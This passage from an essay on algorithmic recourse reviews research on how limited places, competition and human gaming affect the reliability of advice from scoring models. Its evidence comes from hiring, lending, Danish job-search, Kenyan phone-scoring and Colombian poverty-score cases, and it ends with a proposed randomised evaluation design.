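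The script in the hiring example would be easy to detect, because only 20% of its users are skilled, compared with 80% of the original active group. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with a conventional statistical test, the institution would need about 1,100 people in each group. Monedo's random sample of 1,967 loans was roughly this size, but it was not designed to include people who had followed advice.

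## Whether advice can hold for everyone when places are limited

When an institution can accept only a fixed number of people, its advice can fail even if it records every outcome correctly, never retrains its model and recommends only real improvement. Suppose the company in the hiring example has 400 interview places. It advises the 600 quiet applicants to raise their activity, and 300 of them do so by taking the demanding programming course, after which 80% of them are skilled. Now 700 people meet the old standard. If the company chooses among them at random, each has a 57% chance of an interview (400/700).

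| Quiet applicants who follow the advice | People competing for 400 places | Chance for each | Followers who get a place | Original invitees who lose theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 300 | 700 | 57% | 171 | 171 |
| 600 | 1,000 | 40% | 240 | 240 |

The last two columns are equal because a follower can only take a place that someone else would have had. The company gains nothing either, since it still interviews 400 people, 80% of them skilled. The followers do keep their new skills, though, and may use them elsewhere.

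The number of places also limits how well any advice can do. If an institution accepts a share α of its applicants, and the same people compete again for the same number of places, the largest share of the rejected group that can succeed is

α / (1 − α),

or everyone if α is at least one half. At an acceptance rate of 40%, the ceiling is two thirds (400 places for 600 people). At 10%, it is 11%. To reach the ceiling, the rejected applicants would have to displace every person whom the institution accepted the first time.

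The hiring example makes following advice look more effective than it usually is, because the company records activity only as high or low. Most scores are finer than that. With a finer score, people who follow standard advice reach exactly the old threshold, while nearly everyone accepted before scores above it. If the same people compete again, the same 400 win. Followers can get places only by aiming higher, and each one who does raises the score that the others need.

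### Simulating repeated rounds

In many real competitions, the winners leave and new applicants arrive. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated this over 50 rounds, starting with 100 applicants. In each round, the ten highest scorers got a place and left. The others received advice on how to reach the lowest winning score, and 8 to 12 newcomers joined them for the next round. The scoring model never changed, unlike the models of Liu and colleagues, which learned from the results of each competition.

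Fonseca and colleagues measured the reliability of advice as the share of people who got a place, counting only those who had first reached the score they were told to reach, so someone who tried and fell short does not count as a failure of the advice.

In one version of the simulation, people either followed their advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability fell over time, and it was close to zero when about half of the rejected applicants followed advice in each round and at least nine newcomers arrived. This happened because there were too few places for everyone who followed the advice. In the first round, if 45 of the 90 rejected applicants reach the old threshold, at most ten of them can win a place, and the rest remain in the next round.

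In this version, the threshold hardly moved, but everyone who followed advice got the same score, so many people tied for a few places. An institution that checked only whether its threshold had changed would have wrongly concluded that its advice was sound.

In two other versions, people could overshoot or fall short of the recommended score. Advice was generally more reliable in these versions because fewer people reached the threshold at once. When there were fewer newcomers than places, the threshold sometimes fell, so the advice worked but people put in more effort than they needed. The threshold stays the same only if the number of people who reach it in each round matches the number of places, which rarely happened.

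(The paper's summary says that reliability fell as advice became harder to follow. This seems to be a slip, because higher values of the setting in question make advice easier to follow, and the researchers themselves blame the low reliability on too many people adapting.)

With 12 newcomers a round, 688 people compete for 500 places over the course of the simulation, so at least 188 get no place whatever advice they receive. The simulation shows how competition alone can affect the reliability of advice, but the exact reliability figures do not carry over to any real institution, because the applicants were artificial and the researchers trained the scoring model on random labels.

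Fonseca and colleagues suggest that institutions tell people their odds, in the form "if you make these changes by this date, you have this chance of success". In the hiring example, the company could quote 57%, but to do so it has to predict how many people will follow the advice, which depends on the figure it quotes. If quoting 57% discouraged 200 of the 300 followers, the other 100 would have an 80% chance. The company would need a figure that is still correct after people react to it.

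### An experiment with job seekers

A field experiment in Denmark gives better evidence that people who receive the same advice reduce one another's chances. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, studied all of the roughly 92,000 people in the country who were receiving unemployment benefit. On the official job site, some saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they had listed. Others saw suggestions for different occupations, based on the moves of similar workers. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site. The researchers also gave advice to a larger share of job seekers in some regions than in others.

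In regions where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, those who received either kind worked and earned 8.5% to 9.5% more over the following year than the control group, but where more than three quarters got advice, recipients did no better than the control group. Job application records suggest that people who got advice were crowding into the same occupations.

Unlike in recourse, no model had rejected the people in the experiment, and the advice concerned where to apply, not what to change about themselves. These differences may be why the people without advice were not harmed. If anything, they did slightly better where many others received advice, because some of their competitors had moved to other occupations. In the hiring example there is only one employer, so everyone who succeeds by following advice displaces someone else.

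### Choosing whom to advise and how high they should aim

An institution could try to anticipate the competition before it gives any advice. Jabbari's method, published in September 2026, chooses both who gets advice and what score each person should aim for. It looks for the policy that minimises

C − λV.

C is the average effort of everyone in the rejected group, including effort on failed attempts. V is the share of that group that the institution accepts after resetting its threshold to fit the number of places. λ sets how much weight success gets against effort. If λ is 10, a rise of ten percentage points in the success rate justifies one extra unit of average effort. For a numerical feature such as age or working hours, one unit is one standard deviation. Nobody can be asked for more than a fixed amount of effort.

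The problem is hard to solve because each recommendation affects the threshold that decides whether the others work. Acceptance also jumps from no to yes at the threshold, which gives a step-by-step search no slope to follow. Jabbari replaces the jump with a smooth curve, so that a person just below the threshold counts as partly accepted, and requires these partial acceptances to add up to the number of places. A standard result in calculus, the implicit function theorem, then shows how far the threshold moves after a small change in the advice:

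rise in threshold = (extra acceptances at the old threshold) / (acceptances lost per unit rise in the threshold).

For example, suppose higher targets would lift 20 more people over the old threshold, and each 0.01 increase in the threshold excludes ten people. The threshold must then rise by 0.02.

The algorithm starts with a provisional set of targets and works out the easiest way for each person to reach their target. It then finds the new threshold, calculates how small changes to the policy would affect C − λV once the threshold has moved, and uses the result to adjust the policy. It repeats these steps 500 times, then turns each provisional recommendation into a definite yes or no, though the resulting policy may not be the best possible.

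Jabbari tested the method on four real data sets about incomes and credit and on two artificial ones, usually with an acceptance rate of 40%. Advice aimed at the old threshold took people effort to follow and worked barely better than no advice, as expected when scores are finely graded.

Anticipating the new threshold helped, but success depended heavily on how much people could change. On Californian income data, raising the limit on change from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the success rate from 9.6% to 51.4% and average effort from 0.05 to 1.11. A simpler policy, which gave the same raised target to everyone who could reach it, had about the same success rate at the higher limit, with an average effort of 0.61. Across the data sets, individual targets produced the highest success rates, but a common target generally achieved low and middling rates with less effort.

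With 1,000 applicants and the number of places unchanged, a success rate of 51.4% means that about 308 of the 600 rejected people get a place and about 308 of the 400 originally accepted people lose theirs. Jabbari acknowledges that people can lose out in this way, but C − λV does not count their loss. The exchange may still be worthwhile if it fills the places with better-qualified people. The method assumes that people who change their features become as qualified as anyone else with those features, so it assumes that nobody is gaming.

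The tests also covered cases where only some people act on their advice. On the German credit data, 31.2% of the rejected group succeeded when everyone followed the advice and 20.9% when half did. Halving the number of followers cut the group's success rate by only a third because the remaining followers faced less competition. As in the other simulations, nobody in these data sets received advice.

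### Who gets the advice and who does the work

Much of the effort that Jabbari's method saves comes from advising fewer people. In one test on artificial data, the policy advised only some of the people who could have reached the old threshold. Advising all of them raised average effort by half, from 0.148 to 0.223, but nearly all the additional effort went into failed attempts, and the success rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%.

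However, on American census data, the method advised 84% of eligible men but only 67% of eligible women. "Eligible" here means able to reach the old threshold within the budget. The policy raised men's success rate by about 23 percentage points and women's by about 11. The objective adds up effort and success over the whole group, so advice goes to the people whose success rises most per unit of effort. If men start closer to the threshold, for whatever reason, they will tend to get more of the advice.

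Advising everyone would not make the competition equal either. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) added two groups to the earlier simulation. The strongest applicants in each group were alike, but the weaker ones in the disadvantaged group started with lower scores. The model accepted people from both groups at similar rates, which meets a common standard of fairness. But with the largest starting gap and equal effort in each round, successful members of the disadvantaged group did 64% more work in total and waited about 1.6 rounds longer than successful members of the other group. When the disadvantaged group tried twice as hard, they succeeded at about the same time as the other group but still did 61% more work.

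Dividing the places between the groups in proportion to their size almost removed the delay. It also cut the extra work from 64% to 21% when both groups tried equally hard. But when the disadvantaged group tried twice as hard, the extra work rose slightly, to 67%.

Bell and colleagues also tried a method from Ferrario and Loi, which retrains the model on invented records of people who have followed advice. In the equal-effort case, this reduced the extra work from 64% to 24% but lengthened the delay from 1.6 rounds to 2.5. They suspect that the method made the threshold easier to reach, so more people reached it and competition became harder. When the number of places is fixed, making advice easier to follow is of limited use to a group that starts behind.

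### Whether it is acceptable to withhold advice

A company with 400 places knows that if it advises 600 people to take a year-long course, many of them will not get the interview they hoped for. The argument for advising fewer people is that it spares some of them a wasted year and gives the others a better chance. Jabbari's test of selective advice and the Danish experiment both support this argument. Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice to the people who benefit from it most and keeping the programme small. Suggesting other occupations, for instance, mainly helped people who had been looking for work in occupations with poor prospects.

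But someone who gets no advice is worse off in one respect than someone who follows it and fails, because nobody gave her the choice. She may not know that other people had it. Jabbari's policy can also use features she can't change. And withholding advice may not stop her from competing, since she can learn what to do from someone who got it.

It also matters who decides whether to offer recourse, because institutions may withhold it for their own benefit. In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen and Vorobeychik (2025) study institutions that do this because the advice would also help people manipulate their features. They find that these institutions often withhold recourse, which leaves people worse off, especially in sensitive groups. Subsidies for recourse made the institutions more willing to offer it. An institution could easily describe such withholding as protecting applicants from a crowded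 competition.

Selective advice is therefore hardest to defend when it is secret. An institution could still tell everyone why it rejected them, as American lenders must, and announce how many people it will coach and how it chooses them. It could also avoid choosing by publishing one realistic target, above the old threshold, along with the odds. People who cannot reach the target, or do not like the odds, would then decide not to try. This favours people with savings, who can more easily risk a year on a 57% chance. But it leaves the decision with the person taking the risk, and in Jabbari's tests a common target often took less effort for the same success.

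If the company guarantees interviews to 100 people who take the course, only 300 places remain for everyone else, so honouring the advice would not remove the conflict. Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2024), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport*, propose choosing advice for a whole population at once, taking into account how many people already have the recommended features. This could reduce crowding where there are several ways to succeed, but it would not increase the number of places.

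### Where places really are fixed

The conflict is greatest for a single vacancy, a scholarship or a university course, where the number of places is set before anyone applies. Even there, the ceiling of α / (1 − α) applies only when the same people compete for the same places. A university has new places every year, and last year's successful applicants do not return, so a rejected applicant's chances depend mostly on the number and quality of new applicants. The university can influence those chances to some extent. Fonseca and colleagues suggest choosing a class size that keeps the threshold stable, and *The Game Of Recourse* (Bell, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2024) mentions limiting the number of applications.

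Lending fits the description less well, although Fonseca and colleagues and Jabbari use it as an example. A bank may have a fixed amount to lend this year, but if 300 more people become good risks, it has a reason to raise more money, and its competitors have a reason to lend to them. Over a few years, advice that really improves people's ability to repay could work for nearly all of them. Some lenders may choose to accept a fixed share of applicants, but they can change that policy. Bell and colleagues also write that precise advice from lenders does not seem to exist outside the research literature.

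Hiring lies in between. A company can interview only a limited number of people in one round, but applicants can go elsewhere, so a shortage of places at one employer may not mean a shortage overall. Suppose, similarly, that two lenders have 400 places between them for 400 rejected applicants. Lender A has 100 places, but 250 of the applicants would find its requirements easier to meet than lender B's. Lender B has 300 places and is easier for the other 150. Everyone can get a loan, but 150 people have to make a harder change because A has too few places. Moving 150 places from B to A would let everyone make the easier change.

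Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, developed a method for finding such arrangements. A central planner assigns each applicant to one institution, and an assignment is worth less the more effort it requires. They tested the method on credit card and criminal justice records, with 200 applicants, 15 models acting as the institutions, and as many places as applicants. In the ideal case, every applicant takes their easiest route. When the places were distributed unevenly at random, the best assignment achieved 84% of the ideal value on the credit data and 83% on the criminal justice data. Moving places freely between institutions raised both figures to 100%, and more modest moves raised them to 95% and 93%. The method would work only if competing lenders accepted the planner's decisions, and few would have a reason to give up customers to a rival.

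When there are fewer places in total than applicants, some people must go without. A planner who maximises total value will then favour those who need the least effort. Khotanlou and colleagues also tested an objective that gives more weight to people with difficult routes. On the criminal justice data, it doubled the value of the worst assignment and lowered the total by only 3.4%. The worst-assignment value covers only people who received a place, so it does not show how those left without one fared.

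## What people do when they learn how they are scored

In their simulations, researchers set in advance how many people follow the advice. Altmeyer and colleagues used 5% of the rejected class in each round, Liu and colleagues used 20% to 70% of rejected applicants, Jabbari's tests used half or all of them, and König and colleagues used everyone. Whether the advice stays valid depends on that number and on whether people improve or only raise their scores.

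Researchers have studied how real people respond to scoring, but little of this work concerns people who received an explanation of their own rejection. In most field studies, people responded to a formula that applied to everyone, or to a rule they had heard about or guessed. These responses show what people are willing and able to do. An individual explanation might affect their behavior more, because it lists the changes they need to make, or less, because it comes with a rejection.

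### An experiment that disclosed the formula

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them every week. It imitated lending apps popular in Kenya, which use phone records to decide whether to lend. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their formulas predicted characteristics such as income and intelligence instead.

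The app assigned each participant a random challenge each week. Some challenges required nothing, and others paid for a single behaviour, such as receiving calls. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. Some participants learned only what the characteristic was. Others also saw the payment formula in plain words, with sliders for calculating their earnings. In an example from Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 appendix, the payment started at 200 shillings and rose by 5 for every ten calls made. It fell by 1 for every ten texts sent, and by 1 more for every ten texts sent or received in the evening.

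Participants who did not see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Across all the formulas, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% for participants who saw the formula. The individual estimates are imprecise. For example, participants who saw the standard income formula made about 14 more calls a week and sent about 17 fewer texts, but neither change was statistically significant.

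The researchers also tested formulas designed to anticipate gaming. They used the single-behaviour challenges to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change, then gave less weight to the easy ones. In the new income formula, for example, the penalty for each text sent fell from about 0.4 cents to 0.1 cents. The table shows the typical difference between what people earned under the formulas and what they would have earned based on their true characteristics.

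| Type of formula | Participants did not see it | Participants saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to anticipate gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formulas raised the error by 23%. The formulas that anticipated gaming, when disclosed, had an error only 9% above that of the undisclosed standard formulas. People's responses to disclosure were therefore large enough to matter within a week, and the researchers could prepare for some of them.

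The experiment measured average changes in behaviour, not the share of people who acted, so it gives no adoption rate for the simulations. Its results cover only the weeks in which people accepted the challenge and uploaded their data. The participants were also unusually well prepared. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers discussed with each of them how to change different behaviours. Borrowers without this preparation might respond less, although a large loan would give them a stronger reason to try.

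The experiment also could not show whether people improve. Making more calls does not raise anyone's income, so every successful response was gaming by design. The phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so the 23% figure may not apply to a credit score that contains more information.

The researchers only simulated retraining the formulas on the behaviour that disclosure produced, using their estimates of how people respond. After about four rounds, retraining did nearly as well as the method that anticipates gaming, but further rounds made it worse. The retrained formula for intelligence eventually did worse than the original.

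Real lenders keep their formulas secret, and people respond to what they can guess. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in one day. They also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people named hoping for a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. People who save for this reason may also become better able to repay, so even a response to a guessed rule can be an improvement.

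### A poverty score that officials learned to change

In 1994, Colombia began giving families a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on their housing, utilities, education and household circumstances. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

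Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over time. The researchers found no such gap when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to misstate their circumstances.

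Officials probably caused much of the change. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers almost exactly matched those of another family in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below the threshold. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31. The drop at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer, which fits the researchers' view that politicians lowered scores to win votes.

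Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about 3 million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. The false answers made families look poorer without changing how poor they were. This is strong evidence that disclosing a formula can lead to gaming on a national scale, but we can learn little from it about how many applicants would act on advice. Camacho and Conover mention only anecdotes about what the families themselves did, such as hiding their assets or borrowing and lending children.

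Some evidence from Indonesia suggests that households adjust their answers themselves. Research cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census there led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. Those households were acting on a guess about what the question was for.

The recourse simulations leave out people like the Colombian officials, who can change an applicant's record without her doing anything. A loan broker paid by commission might have a similar incentive. Colombia's government kept using its old formula for about six years after disclosing it. In 2003 it responded with a new questionnaire and a new formula, which it kept secret.

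### Borrowing another person's credit history

In the United States, a credit card holder can add an "authorised user", who may use the account without being liable for its debts. The account's history, including the years before she joined, then appears on her credit record. From 2007, companies sold places on strangers' accounts. The buyer received neither the card nor the account number, so the purchase could change her score without changing her finances.

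In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), Avery, Brevoort and Canner estimated how much a person could gain in this way. They took 232,467 credit records from 2003, added an old account with a perfect payment history to each one, and recalculated the scores. They used a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones and that ranked people from 0 to 100. The extra account raised the average score by 6.9 points, and by 22.4 points for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. It moved more than a quarter of the borrowers in the riskiest category into the next one.

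These figures show how well the method could work, not how many people use it. More than a third of the people in the data were already authorised users, but many cardholders add a spouse or a child for ordinary reasons. Credit records do not show whether an authorised user is a spouse or a stranger, so a scoring model cannot distinguish them, just as the company cannot tell script users from genuine programmers.

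In a more recent study reported by Money (2026), researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison analysed 16 years of credit data. Young adults who were authorised users on relatives' cards had scores about 30 points higher than others their age. They were later 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had started with the same score without this help. For those whose relatives' cards gave them a long credit history, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

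This is some of the best available evidence on whether a higher score reflects a better outcome. Among people with the same score, those with borrowed credit histories were worse risks, as the theory predicts when people change a sign of creditworthiness and not a cause of it. But the difference was modest, and families may add a child to a card for reasons unrelated to her score. New information can also correct an inflated score even if nobody retrains the model. The young adults' scores fell after a few years as they built up their own records, though many already had a car loan or a mortgage by then.

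After lenders complained, Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, announced that it would stop counting authorised users' accounts, according to the loan comparison site LendingTree. It reversed this decision in 2008 because of concerns about equal credit law, which protects the credit histories of spouses. Its next version, FICO 8, counted the accounts but gave them less weight. Ignoring them would have reduced accuracy only slightly. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their own model without these accounts, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0.

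Anyone who had paid for a place on an account could therefore find that it counted for less under the new model. People's responses to a known rule had led the company to change it. But the buyers were not following explanations from a lender, and neither study traced them from a first rejection to a second decision.

Another change in credit scoring had a more benign effect. According to the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, services that report rent to the credit bureaus spread after scoring companies began to count rent payments, and the share of renters with reported payments rose. A tenant who had always paid on time and now reports it gives lenders accurate information they lacked, without gaming the score or becoming more reliable. Advice to report such information would suit applicants who are already qualified but whose records do not show it.

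### Opinions about advice and responses to automated hiring

User studies deal more directly with individual explanations, but they mostly measure what people think of the advice. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises several of these studies. People generally find counterfactual explanations easier to act on than feature attributions, especially after a rejection, and they prefer personalised plans. But a counterfactual that does not fit a person's needs may be worse than an attribution. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire for rating how actionable an explanation seems, but does not establish whether people can carry out the advice they rate highly.

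In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), people played the part of 100 invented users with given circumstances and preferences. They judged 60% of the recommendations from the paper's own method to be reasonable, compared with 33% from Ustun and colleagues' method. These percentages are not adoption rates, but participants found 40% of the better method's recommendations unreasonable even though they did not have to carry them out, so it is unlikely that every real applicant would follow such recommendations.

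Research on automated hiring also tends to measure attitudes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring systems that differed in error rates, explanations and rights of appeal. These choices can show how much job seekers value an explanation, but not what they would do after receiving one.

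Some studies do record behaviour, and it is not always strategic. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) reviews research which found that candidates in AI interviews tend to speak less and make less effort to manage the impression they give, largely because of stress and uncertainty. *Better Together* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different procedures. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI system would evaluate reduced the share who continued their applications by about 53%, with the effect concentrated among women and the most qualified applicants.

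In most recourse simulations, a rejected person either follows the advice or keeps her old features. The trial suggests that some people would leave instead, and that they might not be typical. If the most skilled of the quiet applicants gave up, the skilled share of that group would fall even though nobody had changed a feature. The next model would then be trained on the people who remained.

Applicants also game hiring systems even when they get no explanation of how they are scored. *Better Together* cites a survey in which most applicants admitted to claiming sought-after skills they lacked. An explanation may therefore redirect existing gaming as well as encourage more of it. To measure an explanation's effect, researchers would need to know what similar applicants do without one.

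### A study of the whole loop

None of these studies followed a deployed model from its explanations to people's responses, and then to retraining and a second decision. The Kenyan experiment randomised what people knew but did not retrain a model on their responses. The credit studies cover people's use of a known rule and a revised model, but did not randomise the information. The Danish experiment randomised advice, but gave it to job seekers whom no model had rejected.

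A lender could send every rejected applicant the usual notice of reasons and add specific advice to a random half of the notices. A year later, it would check everyone's records, including those of people who never reapplied. If 30% of the people who received advice had made the recommended change, compared with 18% of the others, the advice would have led 12% of its recipients to act.

The lender would also need to know whether the change made people more likely to repay. It could find out by lending to random samples from both halves, whatever their scores. Comparing people who followed the advice with everyone else could mislead, because followers may be unusually determined. Suppose 60% of the sample without advice repaid, and 61.2% of the sample with it. If the advice affected repayment only through the recommended change, the whole difference came from the 12% who acted because of the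 advice, and their repayment rate rose by an average of 10 percentage points (1.2/0.12).

Measuring improvement would take far more people than measuring adoption. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in adoption with a conventional test, the lender would need about 200 people in each half. To detect the difference in repayment as reliably, it would need to lend to about 26,000 people from each half. If helping people follow the advice raised the share who acted because of the advice from 12% to 40%, and the benefit to each of them stayed the same, lending to about 2,300 from each half would be enough. But the study would then be testing the advice and the help together.

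The lender could separate the effects of advice from those of outside events by advising most rejected applicants in some regions and few in others, as the Danish researchers did. It would then train a separate model for each set of regions. A national recession should affect both sets, so if the models consistently diverged, the likely cause would be the advice. The study would need many regions, because a local factory closure could also change one of the models. Applicants might also pass the advice on to friends in the other set of regions, which would make its effect look smaller.

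After each retraining, the lender would test all its earlier advice on the new model in two ways. It would calculate whether the model accepts someone who did exactly what the advice said, and check whether it accepts the people who tried to follow it. The advice could do well on the first test and poorly on the second if, for example, people took longer than expected and their other circumstances changed in the meantime.

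Small phone loans would be a practical starting point, because borrowers repay them quickly and the apps already record the relevant behaviour. Other lenders could begin with the first of the two checks, which needs no experiment. A lender that has kept its old advice could test it against its current model and count how much would still lead to acceptance. This would replace an assumed failure rate with a measured one, though it would not show why the advice had failed.
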